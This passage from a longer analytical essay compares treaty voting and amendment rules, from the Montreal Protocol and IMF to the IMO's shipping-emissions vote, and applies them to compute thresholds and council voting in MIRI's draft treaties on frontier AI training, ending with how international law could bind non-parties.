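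The double majority stops the larger group from imposing decisions on the smaller. If 150 developing and 48 developed states all voted, the developing states could reach the two-thirds threshold of 132 by themselves, but they would still need the votes of 25 developed states. The original 1987 text instead required the majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which favoured the heaviest users. Parties replaced that requirement in 1990, when they were trying to persuade developing countries to join.

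Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol have made substantial changes. The protocol at first required developed countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century. A 1990 adjustment required a complete phase-out by 2000, and a 1992 adjustment moved the date to 1996. But the parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus, without a vote, so no powerful party has had to decide whether to obey an adjustment it voted against. The voting rule may have encouraged consensus, since a government that expects to lose a vote has little to gain by holding out. The parties might also have agreed without it, because companies were developing substitutes and the largest producers had come to support a ban.

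Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol lets a majority bind all parties to eliminate a chemical the treaty already lists, but adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. When parties wanted to cut hydrofluorocarbons, which do little harm to ozone but warm the climate, they had to negotiate the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which the United States did not ratify until 2022.

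The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, can change its founding treaty for all its members. A member, a governor or the executive board proposes an amendment, and the board of governors approves it. The IMF then asks every government whether it accepts. Once three fifths of the members, together holding 85% of the votes, accept the amendment, it binds the rest too, normally after three months. Votes depend largely on each member's financial contribution. The United States has about 16.5%, so no amendment can pass without its acceptance. Members waited five years for Congress to approve a 2010 reform of the executive board. A majority cannot change some protections, including the right to leave and the rule that no member's contribution may change without its consent.

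Article 108 of the UN Charter also gives the strongest members a veto over amendments. Two thirds of the General Assembly, now 129 of 193 states, must adopt an amendment, and two thirds of the members must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The amendment then binds every member. In 1963, the assembly voted to enlarge the Council from 11 to 15 seats. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the United States and the United Kingdom abstained, but all five permanent members had ratified the change by 1965.

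The European Union goes further than any of these, since its governments can pass laws that bind members who vote against them, as they did with refugee quotas in 2015. No comparable global body exists.

### The vote on shipping emissions

A recent attempt to impose a costly rule by majority took place at the International Maritime Organization (IMO). In 2023 its members unanimously set a non-binding target of cutting shipping's net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by about 2050. The Net-Zero Framework was meant to make ships meet it. *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero* (Gabbatiss, 2025) sets out the terms. Ships would have to cut emissions per unit of energy in their fuel by 4% in 2028 and 30% in 2035, with a stricter second target rising from 17% to 43%. An owner who missed the easier target could pay $380 for each unit of excess emissions, while one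 who missed only the stricter target would pay $100. Researchers at University College London expected these payments to raise $11 billion to $12 billion a year at first for a new international fund.

The IMO's environment committee considered the text in April 2025. Its members normally decide by consensus, and Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez did not want to force through a majority vote. The United States withdrew its delegation midway through the talks. Saudi Arabia, which opposed the framework, then called for a vote and lost 63 to 16. China, India, Brazil and the European Union's members voted for the text. About 25 states abstained, including Pacific islands that wanted a stronger measure.

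The April vote only approved the text for circulation. A second vote, in October, was to decide whether to adopt it. Supporters had won about 80% of the votes cast in April, above the two thirds they would need for adoption. But if the same states voted again, the framework would fail if just 11 of the 63 supporters switched to "no", or if 32 abstained instead.

The US government set out to change those votes. It had warned of "reciprocal measures" in April. In August, Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*, told other IMO members that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate" if they failed to support its position. Shortly before the October meeting, the government made more specific threats against states that backed the framework. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond (2025) lists visa restrictions, sanctions,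 port fees and limits on access to American ports. Majority rule deprives a single state of its veto, but a powerful state can still pressure other voters individually. Each of them must weigh the risk of being punished for its own vote against the benefit of a rule whose adoption depends on everyone's votes.

When the committee met in October, the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed replacing tacit with explicit acceptance, according to the trade publisher Riviera. The change could have determined whether the framework ever took effect. Under tacit acceptance, the rules would probably have taken effect 16 months after adoption. Explicit acceptance would have required 72 governments to approve them individually, and only those governments would have been bound. The text also contained fixed dates that assumed tacit acceptance. As BIMCO pointed out, some requirements might have applied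 retroactively by the time enough states accepted them, if they ever did.

The committee never voted on that proposal. On 17 October Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year. The motion needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 to 49. Kuehne+Nagel's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year* adds that 21 states abstained and eight stayed away. China and India voted for delay after supporting the framework in April. The engine-industry association CIMAC reported that Japan, South Korea, Greece and Cyprus abstained.

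It is hard to know how much the threats contributed. Some governments had practical objections, because the cleaner fuels were scarce and expensive. Others doubted that a pollution convention was the right place to create an international fund. BIMCO thought support had been "less than impressive" even in April, given how many states abstained. The vote also postponed the framework rather than rejecting it, and China's later support suggests that at least one large state saw a difference. Still, the threats came from a country whose ports and markets almost every shipping nation needs, and a few changed votes were enough to cause the delay.

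Only the 108 parties to Annex VI may vote on adopting an amendment to it, but 127 delegations voted or abstained on the adjournment. At least 19 of them therefore represented states outside the annex, which the framework would not have bound. Meyer had pointed out a decade earlier that a standing international body cannot easily exclude members that do not intend to accept a rule, so those members can weaken or delay what the others agree among themselves.

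The United States could have opted out, but it fought hard against the rule, probably because most goods reach America on foreign-flagged ships, which would have had to comply anyway and would have passed on the cost. The August statement focused on higher prices for American consumers. An objection would have freed the US government from a legal duty without protecting its citizens from the rule's effects. With a training limit, by contrast, an American opt-out would allow nearly everything the limit was supposed to stop, because the companies and data centres are largely in the United States.

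### A year of delay, then another

The extra year did not produce agreement. At the committee's regular session in April and May 2026, supporters of the existing text could not reach a compromise with states that wanted to wait until the market was ready, according to the ship-certification company Lloyd's Register (2026). E&E News reported that American officials were by then trying to end consideration of the framework. The framework still emerged largely intact from another round of talks in September, according to *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler 2026).

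The committee met again from 30 November. Most parties still backed the framework, including China, Brazil, the European Union and small-island states, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the head of the US Federal Maritime Commission threatened sanctions on supporters' ships and cargoes. The meeting ended on 4 December without a vote on the framework, and the committee did not reconvene the session it had adjourned the year before.

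Members agreed instead on a three-page outline for a new text. It replaces the two targets with a single one that would split in two at an unspecified later date, and lets companies invest in cleaner shipping rather than pay into the fund. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Negotiations resume in April 2027, and adoption could follow that October. Tonga warned that the outline merely postponed the main arguments.

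Dominguez explained the decision not to vote by saying that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines, implementation and verification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). That is a serious argument, since governments have to enforce whatever the IMO adopts. But it also means that a minority can slow a rule down by making the majority fear what will happen after it wins the vote. By his reasoning, the support needed in practice may be much greater than two thirds.

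Although the committee deadlocked on that measure, the same members adopted another binding air-pollution rule under the same treaty and acceptance procedure. The October 2025 adjournment had also delayed this second plan, which set stricter limits on sulphur and other pollutants in the North-East Atlantic. IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026) reports that members adopted it the following spring and that the limits will apply from 2028. Ships in the area will have to pay for cleaner fuel, but similar control areas already existed elsewhere, and the plan did not require a new fund or a carbon price.

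### What counts as a technical number

States usually let majorities set technical details within an agreement they have already accepted, but resist when a majority tries to impose a substantial new burden. The wording of a rule does not determine whether it is a technical detail or a new burden. The whaling commission and the parties to the Montreal Protocol both changed a permitted quantity to zero. Major whaling states objected or left in response to the whaling change, while the Montreal Protocol change became a major success of environmental diplomacy.

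The difference lies partly in what the states had signed up to. The final objective in the Montreal Protocol's preamble is the elimination of ozone-depleting substances, so a phase-out brought forward a goal that every party had accepted. A permanent limit of zero was difficult to reconcile with the whaling convention's preamble, where the aim is to conserve whales to make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry. Cost also mattered, because refrigerator makers could switch to other chemicals, while whaling fleets had no substitute that would have kept them in business.

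The Net-Zero Framework falls between these cases. It was formally a new chapter in an existing annex, and IMO members had accepted the goal of net-zero emissions in 2023. But that goal had no legal force, and a charge worth billions of dollars a year is quite unlike MARPOL's usual rules. The amendment procedure that the framework's supporters were using had earned its reputation on minor matters such as garbage forms.

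### Lowering a compute threshold

A reduction in a compute threshold could be either kind of change. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP because its parties do not want anyone to build models beyond a certain capability. Better training methods then make that capability cheaper to reach. If a run now needs only 1/*g* of the computation it once did, the threshold that keeps the original level of protection is:

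new threshold = old threshold ÷ *g*

If the computation needed halves every year, *g* is 8 after three years, and the equivalent threshold is 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Lowering the threshold to that figure preserves the original bargain, much as a government adjusts a tax allowance for inflation. If the majority lowers it to 10²⁴ because new evidence has alarmed it, the limit becomes more than twelve times stricter than the one the parties accepted. The majority may be right to be alarmed, but it is then asking the parties to give up more than they agreed to.

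A state with leading AI companies could object even to the smaller change. It might argue that it accepted only a ceiling on computation, and that its researchers were entitled to whatever they could achieve below that ceiling with more efficient methods. A treaty that gives only a FLOP limit leaves this argument open, while one that also states the capability the limit is meant to prevent is much closer to the Montreal Protocol.

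*g* is also harder to measure than a ship's tonnage or a factory's output of CFCs. Methods may improve quickly for writing software and slowly for biology, and some improvements help only very large models. If one expert panel estimates *g* at 4 and another at 16, the new threshold could be 2.5 × 10²⁵ or 6.25 × 10²⁴. A majority that chooses the panel can therefore largely determine the threshold. The parties could agree in advance on how to calculate *g*, and forbid a majority from lowering the threshold further than the calculation allows.

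Even a faithful adjustment burdens additional states. If a country's largest developer trains models with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the original ban at 10²⁶ does not affect it, but the adjusted one does. The treaty still permits the same level of danger, but more countries are now able to create it. Governments that voted for the limit when it restrained only the United States and China may feel differently when it restrains their own companies.

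Whether a dissenting government would accept a lower threshold also depends on what crossing it triggers. If developers only have to report runs above the threshold, lowering it resembles the IMO's fuel-reporting rule, and the government might comply despite its objections. But if those runs are illegal, the same change could prevent a company from training its next model and, in the government's view, deprive the country of a military advantage. The success of a majority rule for reporting is therefore little evidence of whether it would work for a ban.

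Amendments can also take too long. MARPOL requires six months' notice of an amendment and then at least 16 months between adoption and effect. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every year, it falls by a factor of about 3.6 over those 22 months, so the new threshold would be badly out of date when it took effect. Over the Montreal Protocol's two six-month periods, the computation needed would fall by half. Drafters could instead write a falling threshold into the treaty from the start and require a vote to pause it. Governments would then accept the schedule when they ratified the treaty, and a state that disliked the next reduction would need a majority to stop it.

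An opt-out would make a treaty on frontier AI training easier to join, but it could release the states whose training runs matter most. A rule without an opt-out, like article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol, would bind those states for as long as they remain parties. The largest AI powers would probably demand a veto like the one the United States has at the IMF, or at least a double majority in which the few states with frontier developers count as a separate group. If that group had only two members, each would have a veto, because a majority of the group would require both.

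## Who could outvote whom in the draft treaties on AI training

The two most detailed drafts of a treaty on AI training come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. One would let a majority of a fifteen-member council change the limits for every party, including the United States and China. The other would put the United States and China in charge and give each a veto.

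The first draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everyone. The draft is offered as an illustration, and its writers note that they are not policymakers. A few weeks later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reworked much of the same text for a coalition led by the United States and China. Neither draft's voting rule binds states that never join. For those states, both drafts rely on denying them chips and, as a last resort, on force.

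### The same limits in both drafts

Both drafts ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need supervision, and smaller runs need no permission. Many capable models already exist, so both drafts also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train an existing model.

The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The treaty would therefore stop frontier training on the day it took effect. MIRI's researchers chose a level they believed to be safe with 2025 methods, and left some room for those methods to improve.

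A second rule makes the ban easier to enforce. It forbids anyone from keeping a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They can perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

These figures would soon need revision. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third every year, faster than the halving in the earlier examples. To keep the same level of protection, the threshold for the ban would have to fall to 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP after one year and to 10²², the level at which supervision currently starts, after a little over four. The largest cluster allowed without monitoring would have to shrink at the same rate, from 16 chips to fewer than two within two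 years. Both drafts restrict research into more efficient methods to slow this decline, but they assume that some progress will continue. The rule for revising the limits may therefore matter more than the initial limits.

### Six votes out of fifteen

The book draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency. All parties meet in a conference at least once a year, a technical secretariat carries out inspections, and an Executive Council of 15 members makes most of the important decisions. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have permanent seats. The conference elects the other ten for two-year terms, five each year, with seats for every region. The Executive Council has the same composition as the Security Council, but no member has a veto.

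A threshold changes in three steps:

1. The Director-General, who heads the secretariat, proposes a new figure.
2. The council has 24 hours to reach consensus.
3. If it fails, a majority of the members present and voting decides for all parties.

Ten members make a quorum. Some decisions, including appointing or dismissing the Director-General and exempting activities such as medical AI, need two thirds instead of a majority. The draft does not make clear whether the two thirds, like the majority, is counted only among members who vote, but the table is based on that reading.

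| Members voting | Votes to change a threshold | Votes to grant an exemption or replace the Director-General |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | 10 |
| 12 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 6 | 7 |

At a bare quorum, six governments could change the limit for every party. If "present and voting" excludes abstentions, as it usually does, four votes would be enough when ten members are present and three abstain. Another clause requires "a majority" for most council decisions, and an outvoted party might argue that this means eight of the fifteen members.

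The permanent members could not prevent a vote by staying away, because the ten elected members form a quorum by themselves. When the Soviet Union boycotted the Security Council in 1950, the others used its absence to authorise military help for South Korea. In practice all five would probably attend an important vote, so eight is the more realistic number. Even if all five voted against a lower threshold, they could lose by ten votes to five. If the Paris Peace Forum's figures are right, the ten elected members would hold less than a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity.

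The same arithmetic can favour the permanent members. When they all agree, they need only three elected members to impose a threshold on everybody else. They also always have seats, whereas a typical party would spend most years without one.

The draft takes its voting rules from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose board decides most questions by a majority of those voting. Great powers can be outvoted there. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its nuclear safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, although China and Russia voted against. But that vote concerned another country's programme, and the IAEA's board has no power to limit Russian or Chinese nuclear weapons. The superintelligence agency's council would decide what American and Chinese companies may train, so the United States could be outvoted on the training limit. A majority could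 also find that the United States, or any other party, had broken the treaty and order it to give up AI hardware.

### Loosening the limit with the same majority

Eight votes could also raise the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The main obstacle is that the Director-General has to propose the change, so states that wanted a looser limit would need either a willing Director-General or the two-thirds vote required to appoint one. A majority of the council is enough to raise the ceiling for every kind of AI, even though exempting a single self-driving-car project takes two thirds.

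The United States threatened port fees and visa bans over the IMO's shipping vote in October 2025, showing how a powerful state can pressure voters one at a time. A council of fifteen would make this easier, since one government could reverse an 8–7 decision by switching sides. Elected members of the UN Security Council already attract similar efforts to influence them. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that a country's American aid rises by 59% on average when it takes up a two-year seat. Aid is gentler than the threats made at the IMO, but both can sway a government that would lose more by angering a superpower than from one bad decision about AI.

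Drafters could reduce the risk by letting a simple majority lower a threshold while requiring a much larger majority to raise it. Neither of MIRI's drafts does this. Such a rule would also make a mistaken reduction hard to undo, and the states harmed by that reduction might leave the agreement.

### Thirty days under one official

Both drafts let the Director-General immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. Such a change would bind every party for thirty days without any government having voted for it, and would then need the council's approval to continue.

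The speed of training strengthens the case for the emergency power. The 30,000 chips in the earlier example could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 23 hours, less than the 24 hours the book draft sets aside for seeking consensus. The agency would still have warning, because developers must report any run above 10²² FLOP before starting it. Inspectors can also order a pause if a model shows worrying abilities. The emergency power matters most when the danger comes from a whole class of runs that the old threshold left unsupervised.

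The clause is loosely worded, however. It covers "changes", not only reductions, so a Director-General who thought the world urgently needed a model for cyber defence could try to raise a threshold. It also does not forbid reissuing the same change when the thirty days run out. A council that could not agree might face a series of emergency orders, though in the book draft two thirds of its members could dismiss the Director-General.

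Whether an emergency reduction continues after thirty days depends on the council. In the book draft, between six and eight votes would keep it in force. In the US–China draft, either country could end it then, and might be able to end it on the first day, because another clause lets each country veto any decision of the technical body. The drafters probably did not intend a first-day veto, since it would make the thirty days meaningless, but a government that wanted to resume a training run would have a credible argument that the text allows one.

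### Amending the treaty itself

A council majority can change the numbers in the book draft, but it cannot rewrite the treaty. Under Article XIV, the parties formally consider an amendment only if a third of them support it, and it takes effect only if all of them accept it. If the council recommends the amendment, silence counts as acceptance, but one rejection within 90 days defeats it. Even if each of 100 parties had only a 1% chance of rejecting the amendment, independently of the others, it would have only a 37% chance of taking effect.

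The drafters wanted to protect the ban from short-term pressure, and they cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent for making amendment hard. The precedent is imperfect because amendments to that treaty need a majority of the parties, including all five recognised nuclear powers, and then bind only the states that ratify them. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent. Its ordinary amendments fail if any party votes against them, while changes to its technical annexes follow an easier procedure. Even so, the parties first changed the convention's lists of controlled chemicals in 2019, 22 years after it entered into force, and they did so by consensus.

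A party that dislikes a decision will want to call it an amendment, because it can block an amendment alone. The book draft reserves unanimity for "fundamental revisions" to the purpose of an article or to the voting rules, and leaves definitions and methods to the council. If the council raised the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to 10³⁰ FLOP, it would change only a number, but it would legalise every training run that any company could now carry out. A party could fairly object that the council had repealed the ban without the required unanimity. The draft sends disputes between parties to the Executive Council, so the majority that raised the threshold would probably judge the complaint. An independent court or panel would be a better judge, but slower.

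### A council of two

Scher and colleagues replace the agency with a coalition whose Executive Council initially has two members, the United States and China. The council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which does the secretariat's work. They reason that no agreement can succeed without these two countries, and that an agreement is easier to adapt when few states have to approve each change. The earlier model of independent votes supports the second point. In that model, all members approve a proposal 81% of the time when there are two members, 59% when there are five, and 21% when there are fifteen.

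| Matter | Book draft | US–China draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | Five permanent, ten elected | United States and China at first |
| Changing a threshold | Majority of members voting | Either member can veto |
| Keeping an emergency change after 30 days | Majority of members voting | Both must agree |
| Run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | May start if the agency does not respond within 30 days | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
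| Exemption from the ban | Two thirds of the council | Technical body grants it, and either member can veto |
| Short-notice inspection of a suspected site | Majority of the council | Both must agree |
| Amending the treaty | Any party can block | Both must agree, and no other party has a vote |

The rule in the last row is the most drastic in either text. The council may propose an amendment, which it must send to all parties with an explanation. Other parties can make recommendations, but the council need not adopt them. The amendment then takes effect for everyone as soon as the two council members agree. If 100 states had joined, 98 would have no vote on a change to the treaty they had ratified. Even the IMF cannot amend its founding treaty unless three fifths of its members accept.

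The inequality would also affect ordinary decisions. If a French company wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. France would have no say over a run in Texas or Shanghai. In the book draft, by contrast, the company could start if the agency didn't answer within 30 days, although the agency could extend that period as often as it liked.

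Scher and colleagues expect that the council could come to include other powerful states, or states with particular leverage over AI development. It can also invite selected parties to join debates without a vote. But under the consensus rule every new member would gain a veto, which would give the two founders a reason not to admit any. In MIRI's later *Summary* (May 2026), the council consists "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the United States and China. The summary also sketches how the treaty might come about. The two countries first share information and notify each other of large training runs, and then negotiate limits. Other countries join only after that, when there would be little left to negotiate.

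Consensus also weakens the checks on the two council members. A short-notice inspection needs the approval of both, and the clause does not exclude a member from voting on its own sites. China could therefore refuse an inspection of a Chinese data centre, and the United States of an American one. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which MIRI used as its model for these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it, and neither the state that requested it nor the state under suspicion takes part in the decision. The US–China draft compensates by having each country run its own verification effort, with access to everything the technical body learns. That might expose a violation, but it would not give inspectors access to the site.

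### How a veto lets the limit drift

Scher and colleagues argue that consensus makes their agreement resilient to short-term pressure for looser limits. They are probably right about an open attempt to raise the threshold. Even if American companies persuaded their own government, it would still need China's consent, and China is harder to threaten than an elected member with a small economy.

A fixed threshold gets looser as training methods improve, so a government that wanted a looser limit could get one just by vetoing each reduction. The veto therefore favours whichever of the two countries is less worried about AI, even though it looks neutral.

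The schedule of reductions suggested earlier would reverse this advantage, because the more worried country could insist that each reduction go ahead. The reductions might come too fast or too slowly, since nobody can predict algorithmic progress well. The less worried government would know all this before it signed, but it might still prefer the schedule to a council in which other states could outvote it.

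The United States and China could also loosen the limit together. Both have companies that would profit from larger models, and neither would have to fear falling behind if they moved at the same time. The other parties, whose citizens would share the danger, could protest or leave but not block the change. The book draft handles this case better, because the two countries would need at least four more votes at a bare quorum and six at full attendance.

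### Proposals that settle less

Earlier drafters concentrated on the limit and left the voting for later. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a treaty built around a global compute cap, which would ban developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computation. The treaty commits the parties to negotiate the creation of an enforcement agency, so it gives no voting rule for one. This order was reasonable when the idea of a cap was new, but it postponed the question that would most divide governments, since a state can hardly judge a cap without knowing who may lower it.

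In 2025 Rebecca Scholefield and two colleagues proposed a treaty that would build on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Developers above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, security and management. An international network of the institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Technical staff might agree on this faster than diplomats would. But the institutes are part of their governments, so a pause would restrain an unwilling state only if its own institute could not block it. China was not a founding member of the existing network, which formed in 2024.

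Finke suggested in 2026 that a subset of a treaty's signatories could approve a change from one phase of the treaty to another. If the treaty described each phase in advance, a reluctant party would give up less than it would under an open-ended power to set thresholds, because it would already have ratified the stricter phase and could be outvoted only on when that phase began. If the subset had to include both the United States and China, each would again have a veto, but if it had to include neither, they would be unlikely to sign.

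In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), law professors Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both leading countries, the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they add that the development and deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that states can verify, report and have independently audited.

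If Martin and Kelly are right about the incentives, a consensus rule is less of an obstacle than it appears, because neither country would want to veto a limit that benefited it. But even if both governments prefer restraint to a race, they can disagree about whether new evidence justifies cutting the threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. Independent audits would narrow the disagreement by giving both sides the same facts, though the governments could still differ on how much risk to accept.

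### Whether Washington or Beijing would join

The United States would almost certainly refuse the book draft today. The Senate would have to hand control of the country's leading industry to a council where ten elected states could outvote the United States. President Trump has rejected international control of AI altogether, and some American analysts oppose even an agreement between equals. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg 2026) starts from the premise that AI could greatly increase a state's power. Anyone who expects AI to decide which country is strongest will see a vote on limiting AI as a vote on national power, and few governments would submit to such a vote.

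China might find its odds slightly better on a fifteen-member council. If the elected seats followed the Security Council's regional pattern, seven of the ten would go to Africa, Asia and Latin America, where Beijing has many partners. But those partners might not always vote with China, and it would lack the veto it has in the Security Council. Brookings reports that China has ambitions to build an alternative institutional structure for AI governance, which would give it less reason to accept a minority position under rules designed by others.

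MIRI's researchers acknowledged this difficulty in the notes to the book draft. They wrote that governments might find it politically impossible to give an international body so much authority, or might not trust it to stay independent of its most powerful members. They mentioned a bilateral treaty as the alternative, and the November paper proposed one. Since neither the United States nor China could be outvoted on that treaty's council, the remaining objections would be about the limit itself and about letting a rival's inspectors approve or refuse training runs.

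Other countries might then refuse to join. India, France or Japan, for example, would have to accept limits that two foreign governments could rewrite without them. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join anyway, because the two countries are influential, members would gain security and access to AI infrastructure, and sanctions could persuade the rest. Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made, would not be a party. Both drafts would have it declare itself bound by the treaty's principles and accept inspections, much as it does for nuclear material, so it would follow thresholds it could not vote on.

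Even a two-member council depends on each government being able to reach a decision. In the summer of 2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Beijing had announced a new US–China dialogue on AI as a formal outcome of a summit, but Washington had issued no parallel statement. Neither country had a fully mature system for governing frontier AI, and both divided responsibility among many agencies. Under the US–China draft, an emergency reduction expires after thirty days unless both governments approve it. If the American agencies had not agreed by the thirtieth day, the old limit would return without a veto from either government.

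## What general international law can impose on a non-party

A few rules bind every state, including those that never signed a treaty containing them. Genocide is illegal everywhere, and the United States must let foreign ships pass peacefully through its coastal waters although it never joined the UN's law of the sea convention. A limit on frontier training with the same status would bind states that stayed out of the treaty or later left it. No process that creates such rules is likely to impose a compute threshold on the United States or China against its will, but both governments may already have a looser duty to control dangerous training.

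### What the Vienna Convention allows

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty cannot create obligations for a non-party without its consent. Article 35 requires that the parties intend to create the obligation and that the non-party expressly accept it in writing. Silence is not enough, so the tacit acceptance that MARPOL uses among its parties would not bind a non-party.

Some governments might accept a training limit in writing without joining the treaty, much as Taiwan is expected to do under MIRI's drafts. Under Article 37, the parties could not then modify that obligation without those governments' consent, unless the governments had agreed otherwise. A non-party that had accepted a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore keep it when the parties voted to lower the limit to 10²⁵, which would leave the non-party freer than a party that lost the vote.

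Article 36 is more lenient about benefits, presuming that a non-party agrees to a right unless it indicates otherwise. A state that uses the right must respect its conditions. For example, the parties could offer every country access to a shared AI system on condition that the country does not train a larger one itself. This might attract a country with no frontier developers, but the United States and China would have little need of it.

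Judges have stated the consent principle in broad terms. The law professor Guzman (2012), in *Against Consent*, quotes a 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, that there are no rules except those the states concerned have accepted. The full sentence is about armaments. The United States had complained that Nicaragua's military build-up was excessive, and the court replied that no rule limits a state's armaments unless that state has accepted it. The United States lost the case, but its lawyers could now cite the judgment against a training limit, at least if they presented frontier models as military assets.

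Guzman also points out that freedom from a legal duty gives a state bargaining power. If an upstream state may lawfully pollute a river, the downstream state has to persuade or pay it to stop. A non-party to a training treaty could likewise demand payment for limiting its own training.

### How a treaty rule becomes custom

A treaty rule could also bind non-parties by becoming customary international law, a possibility that Article 38 leaves open. Custom needs a general practice that states accept as law, as Follesdal explains in *The Significance of State Consent for the Legitimate Authority*. For example, governments spare foreign heads of state from prosecution because they think the law requires it, whereas they roll out red carpets for them only as a courtesy.

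A 1969 ICJ case over the North Sea seabed shows how hard it can be for a treaty rule to become custom. Under a 1958 convention, neighbours that could not agree on a boundary would normally draw it at an equal distance from both coasts. Germany had signed the convention but not ratified it, and this method would have left it with a small share of the seabed. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the rule had become custom and so bound Germany anyway. The court disagreed by 11 votes to 6. The table lists its reasons alongside the case of a training limit that the United States rejects.

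| What the court looked for | Equidistance rule in 1969 | Training limit without the United States |
|---|---|---|
| A rule suited to become general law | Doubtful, since states had to negotiate first and could opt out | Possible for a broad ban, doubtful for a changing number |
| Wide participation, including the states most affected | Too few ratifications | Missing the state with about 75% of capacity |
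| Extensive and nearly uniform practice | About fifteen boundaries | Most states have no frontier training to give up |
| Belief that the law requires the practice | Not shown | States may hold back only because they lack chips or money |

The conduct of treaty parties reveals little about customary law, because they may be obeying a rule only to keep their promise to one another. As more states join the treaty, fewer remain outside it to show how states act when no treaty binds them. Lawyers call this the Baxter paradox, after the American judge Richard Baxter.

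Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for a majority trying to outlaw a technology on which a few powerful states rely. By 1996 no state had used one in war for half a century, and the General Assembly had repeatedly declared their use illegal. The ICJ still found, by 11 votes to 3, no comprehensive and universal ban in custom or treaty law. The nuclear powers openly relied on deterrence, and many states had voted against the assembly's resolutions or abstained. In 2017, states voted 122 to 1 to adopt a treaty banning the weapons altogether. The United States, the United Kingdom and France said they did not intend ever to join, and denied that the treaty reflected custom or helped to create it. The treaty now has more than 70 parties, none of them a nuclear power.

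A limit that both leading AI states supported would have much better prospects. Sputnik crossed other countries without permission in 1957, and within a few years governments accepted that satellites could do this, because both space powers wanted the freedom and hardly anyone objected. If the United States and China refrained from large training runs for some years and treated this as a legal duty, a custom could form that would bind other countries whose companies later reached the frontier. It would also still bind a party that left the treaty. Custom is therefore a more promising way to bind latecomers than to impose a limit on the leaders.

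Even then, the custom would probably be a general ban without a specific training threshold. States might have to lower a threshold every year, which would leave too little time for their practice to settle on any one value. Numbers can become custom, as with the rule that a country's territorial sea may extend 12 nautical miles from its coast, but that limit has stood for decades.

### Objectors and norms that allow no objection

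If a customary limit formed, a state that had opposed it throughout could claim to be a persistent objector, which would exempt it for as long as it kept objecting. In 1951 the ICJ considered a supposed rule that a country could close off only bays whose mouths were no more than ten miles wide. The court doubted that this was custom, and added that it would not apply to Norway anyway because Norway had always opposed it.

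Under the persistent-objector rule, the objection has to be clear, public and consistent, and it has to begin while the custom is still forming. President Trump's rejection of global AI control at the General Assembly would be good evidence for the United States. A government that supported a limit until it had a frontier company, and only then objected, would be too late. Follesdal describes the rule as weakened, but the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on the subject, kept it in its 2018 conclusions on custom. A state as important to AI as the United States might not need the rule, since its opposition could prevent the custom from forming.

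A state cannot exempt itself from a peremptory norm by objecting to it, and such a norm overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. The bans on genocide, slavery and torture have this status. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention requires the international community of states "as a whole" to accept that the norm permits no exceptions, but as Follesdal notes, this does not require every state to agree. An exemption for objectors would defeat the purpose of such norms. For example, South Africa's long defence of apartheid would have exempted the government that the ban on apartheid was most needed to restrain.

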